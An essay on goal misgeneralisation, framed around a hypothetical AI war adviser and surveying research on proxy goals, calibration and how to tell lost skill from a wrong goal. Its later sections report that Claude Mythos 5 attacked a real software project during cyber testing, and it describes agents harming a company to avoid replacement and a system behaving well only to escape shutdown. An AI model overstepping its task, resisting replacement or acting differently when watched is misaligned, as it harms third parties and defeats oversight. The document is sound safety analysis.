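Results from the war will eventually give some evidence of whether the adviser's skill carries over, but slowly. If the adviser makes a major decision every two weeks and the effects take six months to become clear, it will make about 13 decisions before it learns how the first one turned out. Even then, nobody will know what would have happened under a different plan.

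The lack of a checker in war is a reason to discount the AI's successes in fields where checking is easy. It is not in itself a reason to prefer a general, because human commanders also learn from few wars and cannot replay them. Generals do have a lifetime's experience of how people respond to threats and humiliation, which may help when the facts of a new war are scarce. The Air Force's operators lost to software, but on problems whose facts fitted into 20 pages.

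### Noticing that conditions are unfamiliar

An adviser that recognised unfamiliar conditions could warn the leader or recommend something more cautious. To help it do so, its makers could train a separate program to distinguish past situations from current ones. If the program could hardly tell them apart, that would suggest conditions had changed little. But once the fleet left port, the program would flag every situation as unfamiliar, because almost everything at sea differs from the border, and it would not show which differences mattered.

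Comparing several versions of the adviser is more informative. If they agreed about operations on the border but disagree about operations at sea, their training probably didn't cover the problems at sea well enough to determine an answer. Agreement at sea is weaker evidence that the advice is sound, because every version may have learned from the same simulator and share its gaps. Successive versions of the Go program KataGo all lost to some form of the ring attack.

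The staff can also check the adviser's small predictions, such as when a convoy will arrive or how much fuel it will burn, because the results are known within days. Suppose the adviser makes ten separate predictions, each with 90% confidence, and only six come true. If its confidence were justified, six or fewer would come true only about 1.3% of the time. The staff could start in peacetime by having the adviser predict the movements of foreign naval exercises, since a warning that it is overconfident would come too late to cancel a first strike that had already happened.

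The adviser's confidence may not fall when it should. Many systems calculate a score s and turn it into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the adviser has learned to set s at half its advantage in aircraft. In past campaigns it had two to six more aircraft than the enemy, so its confidence was 73% to 95%. With 16 more aircraft than the foreign navy, its confidence rises to 99.97%, although it has never fought with such an advantage and the navy's missiles may make the extra aircraft worthless. The formula extends the old pattern without accounting for how much the new case differs from the old ones.

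Modern neural networks can have the same fault. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of network makes predictions with almost complete confidence for some inputs far from its training data. Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several remedies and found that, with all of them, confidence became less reliable as conditions moved further from training. Combining several separately trained networks generally worked best. Language models also learn from training how to state their confidence in words, so those statements may be just as unreliable in a new kind of war.

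This creates a problem for any military that lets software act once its confidence passes a set level. White (2026) warns in *Untying the OODA Loop* that predictive tools cannot predict rare surprises, and urges commanders to set strict thresholds, stress-test the algorithms and build in automatic circuit-breakers. A higher threshold would not have stopped the adviser, which was 99.97% confident. A circuit-breaker would be safer if it responded to something other than the adviser's confidence, such as disagreement between versions or a run of failed predictions.

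Daniels recommends testing military AI against battlefield conditions absent from its training. The leader could withhold some scenarios from the adviser's makers, such as an island war or a war with an unfamiliar weapon. The staff would then record the adviser's confidence as well as its results. An adviser that lost 40% of these contests and had predicted that rate would be much safer to consult than one that lost just as often but had put its chance of winning at 95%.

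## How an AI can keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal

The adviser could plan well at sea, predict its results accurately, and still fight a war its leader never wanted. The staff would see successful attacks and well-supplied ships, and might take months to notice that the war was no closer to ending.

### Both failures in one game

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports both kinds of failure in a single game-playing agent. The agent moves through a 3D landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a bot (another player run by a simple program) often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

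When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Such a loss of skill is called capability misgeneralisation.

When the researchers replaced the bot with one that always chose a wrong order, without changing the agent's view, the agent followed it as skilfully as before and kept losing reward. This is goal misgeneralisation, since the agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. It scored far below the 0 or 1 that an agent would usually get by doing nothing or moving at random. The agent could have noticed the problem, because its observations included its past reward.

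Nobody had rewarded the agent for following the bot. Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation only for systems like this, whose training feedback was correct. If the adviser's makers had rewarded it for holding ground, the score would have been wrong, a problem researchers call specification gaming. In either case the leader would face a competent adviser with the wrong aim, but correcting the score would fix only specification gaming.

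### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. Their definition requires that the system earn little reward in the new conditions and that its behaviour look more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed routine. For the second requirement, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the system takes:

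p_agent(τ) = Σ over goals R of P(τ | R) × P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over routines d of P(τ | d) × P(d)

The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if p_agent is larger on average. A test of this method used a small grid maze. One agent walked to where its target had been in training, and the method gave a 99.99% chance that it was pursuing a goal. Another had memorised a single route and moved randomly when it started somewhere else, and the method gave a 7% chance that it was pursuing a goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

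Shah and colleagues also require that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, and that its behaviour fit a different goal. They count a system as able to do a task if its makers could tune it to do the task well in less time than it would take to teach it from scratch. The system doesn't need to want anything or represent a goal internally.

The two definitions can classify the same failure differently. Suppose the adviser sinks the foreign navy efficiently when the leader wants a settlement. This is goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the classification depends on whether the adviser could plan for a settlement if its makers tuned it to. If it has learned nothing about what makes this enemy negotiate, the failure would count as a loss of capability, however good the adviser is at sinking ships.

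The stricter definition is more useful to the leader because it distinguishes an adviser that only needs a better goal from one that would fail even with the right goal. Its weak point is the word "quickly", and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

### Two kinds of robustness

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, suggested treating the ability to cope with new conditions as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for goals. Applied to the adviser at sea, this gives four outcomes:

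| | The intended goal carries over | The intended goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill carries over** | It wins the battles that matter and helps bring about a settlement | It destroys ships skilfully while the war drags on |
| **Skill does not carry over** | It tries for a settlement but loses its convoys | It goes after the wrong targets and misses them |

Because robustness of skill and robustness of goal are separate quantities, more robustness is not always better. Improving the adviser's skill can move it from the bottom right of the table to the top right, where it may do more harm. Mikulik concludes that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in new situations.

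Mikulik admits that there is no obvious way to measure the two quantities. Commenters on *2-D Robustness* raised the deeper problem that behaviour alone doesn't reveal how to divide a system into skill and goal. An adviser that never gets a settlement might lack the skill to get one, or it might be skilfully pursuing a different goal. Another commenter replied that people usually have evidence besides behaviour and can often tell incompetence from a wrong aim. The distinction therefore seems usable, but applying it takes deliberate tests.

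### Why training may not choose the intended goal

Two goals can earn exactly the same reward throughout training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally, with U as the goal that the makers score and Ũ as some other goal.

- Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the same plans are best for both in every training condition.
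- Ũ diverges substantially from U if, in some other condition, every plan that is best for Ũ is very poor for U.

Friedl and colleagues consider a training process that may produce any agent that is fully capable in the training conditions. They prove that if both statements above are true, this process may produce an agent that competently pursues Ũ in new conditions. As with the underspecified training that D'Amour and colleagues studied, neither the agent's results nor more training of the same kind can rule this out.

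The result shows only that this may happen. Real training favours some goals over others, so it might favour the intended one. Langosco and colleagues expect it often to favour a proxy, because proxies tend to be simpler or to be rewarded sooner and more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. In a simulated war, the adviser would get feedback almost at once on whether a ship had sunk, but would get feedback on the quality of the peace only at the end, if the simulator represented peace at all.

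The people who judge the results can introduce another ambiguity. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say, which will be wrong when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to spot. If the engineer's training labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, then under the paper's assumptions a fully capable AI is certain to copy the engineer's judgement. The adviser might have learned to produce whatever war-game umpires call a victory. If the umpires always overrated captured ground, better training would make the adviser reproduce their error more faithfully.

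### The coin, the keys and the shields

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right during training and then moved it to random places. The agent still ran competently to the far right and generally ignored the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it had been collecting coins only by bumping into them.

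It was also hard to say exactly which goal the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the wall at the end, where the coin used to be. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. The part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, while the part that chooses moves kept sending it right.

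In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

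Including a few training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal differ can prevent this failure. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. But Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the share needed varies by game. They built three maze games and varied the share of such levels in each. In a keys-and-chests game, and in one where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, the wrong goal persisted until the share reached about 10%. In the third game, about 1% was enough to prevent the wrong goal.

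They also prove why a small share may not be enough. Let scores run from 0 to 1, let α be the share of training levels in which the goals part, and let ε be how far below the best possible average score training may stop. An agent that pursues only the proxy loses at most α, so it can pass whenever

α ≤ ε

Suppose 1% of the adviser's simulated wars are against enemies who can absorb heavy losses, and training stops once its average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. An adviser whose only goal is to destroy enemy forces could meet that standard. If 80% of its real wars are against enemies who can absorb heavy losses, and pursuing that goal lowers its score by more than 0.5 in each of them, its average score will be more than 0.4 below the best possible.

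Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy, which is to train the agent on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score instead of on levels chosen at random. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. They prove that an ideal version of this method would prevent the failure on every level the method could choose. In the cheese game, all the versions they tried worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner.

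In the keys game, one version of the method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score from the agent's past attempts, and the agent had rarely done well on the levels that mattered. To use the method for an AI strategist, the strategist's developers would need a simulator that includes the right kinds of enemy and can distinguish a good peace from a bad one.

Two goals that lead to the same behavior in a short contest can also lead to different behavior in a longer one. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it, and it can pick up shields for protection. Agents that trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around them and learned to value shields. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters early but kept gathering shields when they could have been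 collecting apples. Agents that had trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem. The adviser's campaigns on the border were short, so goals that had always led it to the same actions could lead it to different ones in a long war.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train a modern AI system in several stages, and a later stage may not erase what an earlier one taught. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with 108 agents in small mazes. Twelve learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. The other 96 learned one such goal and then trained on a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and ran each pair 100 times.

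The agents chose between two objects fairly consistently, although their training had not taught them which to prefer. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects in the maze.

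Early goals often survived the second stage of training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new one.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the total reaches a target. With invented numbers, let the target be 10 and let every feature's value rise equally fast:

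| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red crosses only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

At the start of the second stage, the agent already values a red cross at 5 because it is red, so training adds only 5 more, split between its values for red and for crosses. The agent ends up valuing a red diamond at 12.5 and a red cross at 10, although its latest training rewarded only red crosses.

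In the real experiments, some features mattered more than others. A fuller version of the model, given an agent's whole training history, predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for a version given only the last stage.

This could happen if the adviser's makers first trained it to win battles and later retrained it to end wars well. Winning battles would also help end wars well, so the retraining might strengthen that aim and add little concern for the terms of peace. The retraining could also look easy. Some of Brown and Young's agents showed no drop in performance when their goal changed, because the new object had a feature they already pursued.

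All these agents had the same design, came from a single training run each, and only moved through mazes. The nearly 90% accuracy is good evidence that such agents have stable preferences their makers did not choose, but much weaker evidence about which preferences a military system would have.

### An adviser that learned to destroy forces

Nobody has tested an AI strategist for this failure in a war, so the rest of this case is hypothetical, with invented numbers. Suppose the leaders always wanted to end each war on good terms, and the adviser's makers correctly scored every contest by that goal, but the adviser learned to destroy enemy forces instead. Officers in the war games conceded once they had lost most of their troops, and so did the militias, so both goals led to the same plans in all 60 contests.

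The country across the sea can absorb losses. It has large shipyards, and its government expects to lose power if it gives in after a surprise attack.

| Enemy | Plan | Enemy forces destroyed | Chance of peace on good terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | All-out attack | 80% | 90% |
| Militia | Limited attack and an offer | 30% | 60% |
| Foreign navy | All-out attack | 60% | 15% |
| Foreign navy | Limited attack and an offer | 10% | 55% |

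The adviser recommends an all-out attack against both the militia and the navy. Attacking the militia this way destroys more and makes a good peace more likely. Against the navy, it destroys six times as much but lowers the chance of a good peace by 40 percentage points.

After the first strike, suppose the adviser's fleet sinks ten ships a month and loses five. The enemy builds ten a month and the leader's country builds three. After a year, the adviser has sunk 120 ships and lost 60. The enemy's fleet is as large as it was when the year began, while the leader's is 24 ships smaller. Every monthly report shows two enemy ships sunk for each one lost, and the adviser may have predicted those figures correctly every time. Its staff could check all its small predictions and find nothing wrong. (Human leaders can make the same mistake, as some former officials say they did over the targets struck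 in Iran.)

Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world, such as the absence of a major world war, stay fixed during training. A system's goal may depend on such a feature without anyone knowing. In this case, the fixed feature is that no past enemy could replace its losses.

### How an enemy could use the proxy

An enemy who knew that the adviser wanted to destroy forces could give it easy victories. This is also an inference, but the sphere game shows the principle on a small scale, because once the researchers knew that the agent followed its partner, they could lead it to the wrong spheres.

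Suppose the adviser's fleet can either guard the strait and sink about two supply ships a week, or sail north and sink six old patrol boats a week that the enemy has left there. If the adviser measures success by vessels sunk, it sends the fleet north. The enemy loses boats it was going to scrap and gets its supply ships through. Counting tonnage instead would help only until the enemy sent out old freighters.

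Better sensors would help against decoys, but not here, because these boats are real. More search wouldn't help either, because the adviser has already found the best plan for its own goal. A stronger planner with the same goal would sail north sooner. This makes a wrong goal harder to repair than KataGo's failure to recognize rings, which more search at least reduced.

If the enemy wanted to exhaust the leader's country, it could also prolong the war by supplying just enough targets each month to make another offensive look worthwhile.

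The enemy has the same difficulty as the leader in finding out which goal the adviser learned. Its analysts can't tell from the six campaigns they have studied, because destroying forces and making a good peace called for the same plans in all of them. They would have to experiment, perhaps by leaving a few worthless boats exposed early in the war and seeing whether the fleet came after them. They would risk little, and one clear result would be enough. An enemy with a copy of the adviser could find out before the war began.

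### When more skill does more harm

If an AI adviser were incompetent, its first offensive would probably fail, and the leader would stop listening to it. A competent adviser with the wrong goal keeps winning, and each victory seems to justify the next attack. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent risks only accidents, whereas one that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

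A simple formula shows when skill stops being an advantage. Let s be the share of its aims that the adviser achieves, and q the chance that its goal is wrong. Let g be the benefit if it fully achieves the right goal and h the harm if it fully achieves the wrong one. The expected result is

s × [(1 − q)g − qh]

More skill improves the expected result only if the term in square brackets is positive. If a wrong goal would do ten times as much harm as the right one would do good, that term is zero at q = 1/11, or about 9%. Above that, more skill makes the expected result worse.

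The adviser's 60 wins are good evidence about s, at least in familiar conditions, but they are no evidence about q, because the adviser would have won them with either goal. A leader who thought there was a 20% chance of a wrong goal before the first contest should still think the chance is 20% after the sixtieth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues pass on a related warning that techniques that make a system's skill hold up better in new conditions could worsen outcomes if they leave its goal uncorrected.

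Becoming more skilled can put an AI in situations where the goal it learned and the intended goal call for different actions. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was bad at chopping, improving always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared almost all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Similarly, a strong AI strategist might destroy the only government able to sign a peace, which one that can barely win would have little chance of doing.

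An AI with the wrong goal could also use its skill at persuasion to mislead people. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to book restaurants for its user before the Covid-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, the user asks for a video call, and the assistant lies about the risk of infection to get the user to a restaurant. An adviser with the wrong goal could argue just as persuasively against negotiating. Shah and colleagues also describe a system that behaves perfectly throughout training because it knows its makers would shut it down for acting on its real goal. Both examples are hypothetical, but a perfect record would be no evidence that an AI isn't like the second system.

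### Whether toy agents say much about language models

One objection is that nobody instructed the CoinRun agent to collect the coin. It received only images and rewards, so it had no way to learn why the coin mattered. A leader could instruct a modern language model to end the war on good terms, and the model would interpret the instruction correctly. Shah and colleagues also concede that they built many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

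The objection is strong against crude proxies such as running to the right, but a system that understands a goal may still not pursue it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early language model, ten examples of solving sums such as x + y − 3 by first asking for the two unknown values. On sums with no unknowns, it still asked questions like "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. Current models are far more capable and would be unlikely to make that mistake.

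In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained them by a concern for affordability, and the other's by a fondness for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical statements of those preferences. The first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. So a language model's training examples can also fit more than one set of values, and earlier training can determine which set it learns.

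The same study is also good evidence for the objection, because the documents let the developers choose the value. Li and colleagues tested the method on models acting as a company's email agent. Each model discovered that it might be replaced and could try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. Teaching the models the reasons for good behaviour before training them on examples cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. If this worked as well for an AI strategist, its makers could explain what victory is for before training it to win.

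This effect may not always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results with a similar method. Documents about misbehaving AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. This is also a reason not to assume that early goals persist in language models as they did in Brown and Young's mazes. Current models do sometimes act against their makers' wishes. Dunton (2026) reported this of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, but such behavior alone doesn't show that the models had learned a wrong goal.

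The objection should reassure the leader more if the adviser is a language model that plans from written instructions than if that model was also trained on millions of simulated wars. The later training would reward whatever won in the simulator, so the model would be more likely to learn a crude proxy for the intended goal.

An instruction can be ambiguous in the same way as a reward. In all 60 contests, the enemy was completely defeated before the leaders got terms that satisfied them. A model that had learned from those contests could understand "good terms" and still conclude that the leaders would accept nothing less than complete defeat. The leaders could prevent this by telling the model what they would accept from an undefeated enemy, but governments often haven't decided that when a war begins.

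## How to tell lost skill from a wrong goal

Suppose the leader follows the adviser's recommendation and strikes first. Two months later, the leader's army has landed on an enemy island and needs supplies. The adviser sends the convoy's escorts north after an enemy squadron, and they sink four warships. Meanwhile, enemy submarines sink nine of the 20 supply ships, and the army has to withdraw.

Lost skill could explain this. On the border, supply lorries seldom needed guards while the enemy's main force was busy, and the adviser expected the same at sea. It was trying to supply the army and misjudged the danger.

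A wrong goal could explain it too. The adviser may have expected to lose about nine supply ships and sent the escorts north anyway, because it had learned to destroy enemy forces and valued destroying four warships more than saving the supply ships.

The staff could start with the forecast the adviser filed with its plan. A forecast of one lost supply ship would suggest lost skill, and a forecast of nine would suggest a wrong goal. But the adviser is the system under suspicion and it made the forecast, so the staff also need evidence from its behavior.

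### Whether the errors scatter or point one way

One campaign gives only one sample of the adviser's decisions. The staff could return a simulator to the morning of the decision and run the adviser repeatedly, since AI systems often choose partly at random. Suppose experts agree that the best plan sends 40% of the warships north. Two advisers might produce these plans:

| | Share of warships sent north in five runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error |
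|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered plans | 10%, 20%, 30%, 60%, 80% | 40% | 0 | 680 | 680 |
| One-sided plans | 62%, 64%, 66%, 68%, 70% | 66% | 676 | 8 | 684 |

Bias is the distance from the average plan to the best one. Variance is the average squared distance of the plans from their own average. Together they account for the whole average squared error:

error = bias² + variance

The two advisers do about equally badly, but the first one's errors are scattered, while the second one's consistently favor the north. A wrong goal could cause that pattern, but so could a fixed false belief. KataGo, for example, kept losing its rings because it misjudged them, although its goal was still to win. Scattered errors are therefore fairly good evidence of lost skill, but one-sided errors could come from either lost skill or a wrong goal.

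### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how more capable AI systems will fail. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 100% for the scattered plans above and about 1% for the one-sided ones.

They gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times each. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance.

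When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer attempts were less consistent even though they scored about as well. Because this compares attempts at the same question, the fact that harder questions take longer can't alone explain the difference.

Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of increasing size to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

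If an AI strategist behaved like this, its mistakes in a long war would look more like accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, these tasks had known right answers, and the researchers think the training objectives were sound. They worry that if an objective is badly specified, the bias it causes would account for most of the remaining errors as better models make fewer errors of other kinds. A strategist trained to hold ground or sink ships could have this problem. The models date from 2025, so current ones may show different trends.

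### Changing the facts, the goal and the computing time

The staff can tell a false belief from a wrong goal by changing one thing at a time. They could first tell the adviser that submarines are waiting and that the convoy will lose nine ships without its escorts. If the adviser then keeps the escorts with the convoy, it had lacked that information. If it still sends them north, its decision has some other cause.

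They could then restate the goal, telling the adviser to get the convoy through and to treat sunk warships as worth nothing. An adviser that has lost its skill will probably still fail, while one with a wrong goal may succeed at once. Suppose the leader initially puts the chance of a wrong goal at 20%, and that the adviser would pass this test 90% of the time if its goal were wrong but only 20% of the time if it had lost its skill. If it passes, the chance of a wrong goal rises to

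(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 53%

A pass doesn't make the adviser safe to use, because the leader may not think to spell out the next goal so plainly.

More computing time can also help distinguish lost skill from a wrong goal. An adviser that failed because it searched too little should protect the convoy better when it has longer to plan. An adviser whose goal is to sink warships will find better ways to sink them, and the convoy may do worse. A lack of improvement is weak evidence either way, since KataGo still lost some ring-shaped groups of stones after enormous searches.

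Repeated runs give a clearer result. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 plans would cut the scattered adviser's error from 680 to about 21, but it would cut the one-sided adviser's error only from 684 to about 676. Real plans are harder to average, since sending half a fleet by each of two routes may be worse than sending all of it by either one. The staff would also have to do the repeated runs before the fleet sailed, because they couldn't restart the war afterwards.

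### Whether another goal predicts the choices

If the adviser has a wrong goal, the staff should be able to name that goal and use it to predict what the adviser will do. They could give the adviser 20 pairs of plans, where one plan in each pair sinks more warships and the other makes a good peace more likely. An adviser choosing at random would have only about a 0.02% chance of picking the warship plan 18 or more times.

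That result would be much less impressive if the staff had searched for a goal to fit the choices. With 1,000 unrelated candidate goals, there is about an 18% chance that at least one would match 18 of 20 random choices. The staff should therefore find the goal using some of the choices and test it on the rest, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents.

An adviser that wrongly believed sinking warships was the quickest way to peace might make the same 18 choices. Some of the pairs should therefore state plainly that sinking the warships will not bring peace closer.

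### Claude Mythos 5 as a hard case

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

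The model had reasoned that the project's maintainer, the person who looks after its code, was part of the simulation. That sounds like a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by correcting the mistake. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

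With about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A lack of information therefore doesn't explain the behaviour. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although the year really was 2026. It gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability is a poor explanation too.

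Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They think the model's conclusions depended partly on what would let it finish its task acceptably. They suspect that training encouraged this, but say their evidence on the cause is indirect.

A wrong goal still doesn't fully explain the case. The model held back in 22 of the 25 runs with the explicit instruction, so it usually respected the limit when the limit was plain. It also failed to act on knowledge it could state when asked, which resembles a lapse of skill. I find the wrong-goal reading more useful here because the errors consistently favoured finishing the task, but the evidence doesn't rule out a mixture.

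The simplest check on the adviser would fail if its problem were a mixture of lost skill and a wrong goal. The adviser's preference for sinking warships could distort its forecast, so that it predicted the loss of one supply ship instead of nine. The staff would then read the forecast as evidence of lost skill. To guard against this, they could put the same question to a separate copy that is not working on the plan. If the copy predicts nine losses, they should suspect that the adviser's goal distorted its forecast.

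The wording of that question would matter. In one comparison, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Anthropic agrees with much of AISI's assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

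AISI's larger experiment shows why that is hard to settle. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an uninvolved party in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would last outside a test. If the adviser could recognise a war game, the same doubt would apply to its 54 victories over the state's own officers.

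OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also never attempted the final stage. When it stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly described practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. Two models can therefore both make no attempts, although one of them might attack if it became more capable. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the final stage in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it described the results it was seeing as fabricated.

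All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and much of it depends on what the models wrote about their own reasoning. It is better evidence of how the tests work on a real system than of how a military adviser would behave.

### Whether the distinction is real

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, doubted that researchers could reliably tell lost skill from a wrong goal. They can observe what a system does, but usually not what goal it has learned, if any. The system may be following a bad rule of thumb that observers merely describe as a goal.

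A wrong goal can also look like incompetence. Hadshar describes a program that learned to treat tumours photographed beside a ruler as malignant, and so failed on more varied pictures. People could describe it as good at finding rulers or bad at diagnosing cancer. Hadshar adds that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose wrong goal makes it visibly incompetent. That is less reassuring for war plans, because nobody can check in peacetime whether a plan would end a war well, the way a doctor can check a diagnosis with a biopsy.

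Lost skill can also look like a wrong goal. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that many planning agents pursue imagined targets that are impossible to reach. An adviser with this fault might keep sending ships after a squadron that doesn't exist, and its staff might conclude that it cared only about hunting enemy ships. Zhao trained a component to estimate whether a target was feasible and reject it if not, which significantly improved several kinds of agent without changing their goals.

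Hadshar is right that behaviour alone can't prove what is inside a system. But Hadshar also suggests that if a capable system acts as though it has the wrong goal, people may have to treat it as misaligned whatever is going on inside.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a practical reason to distinguish lost skill from a wrong goal. They consider a system in which one learned part predicts the results of each action and another scores those results. The system then chooses the plan with the best score. Better predictions usually make lost skill less likely, but if the scoring is wrong, they can help the system reach the wrong result.

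Suppose guarding convoys gives a 70% chance of a good peace and hunting warships gives 20%. An adviser has a 60% chance of picking the plan that really serves its goal when its predictions are poor, and a 90% chance when they are good.

| Chance of a good peace | Poor predictions | Good predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser that wants a good peace | 50% | 65% |
| Adviser that wants to sink warships | 40% | 25% |

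Making the adviser a better planner helps in the first row and does harm in the second. The leader therefore needs to know only whether better planning would bring a good peace closer, not what the adviser "really" wants. The staff can test this if their simulator represents peace reasonably well.

### Which remedy suits which failure

| Remedy | If the adviser has lost its skill | If it has the wrong goal |
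|---|---|---|
| More training at sea with the same scoring | Usually helps | May make it better at pursuing the wrong goal |
| More time to plan, or better intelligence | Often helps | May do harm |
| Choosing the typical plan from many runs | Reduces scattered errors | Has little effect |
| Training on wars where the two goals need different plans, with a good peace scored correctly | Helps only as extra practice | Addresses the cause |

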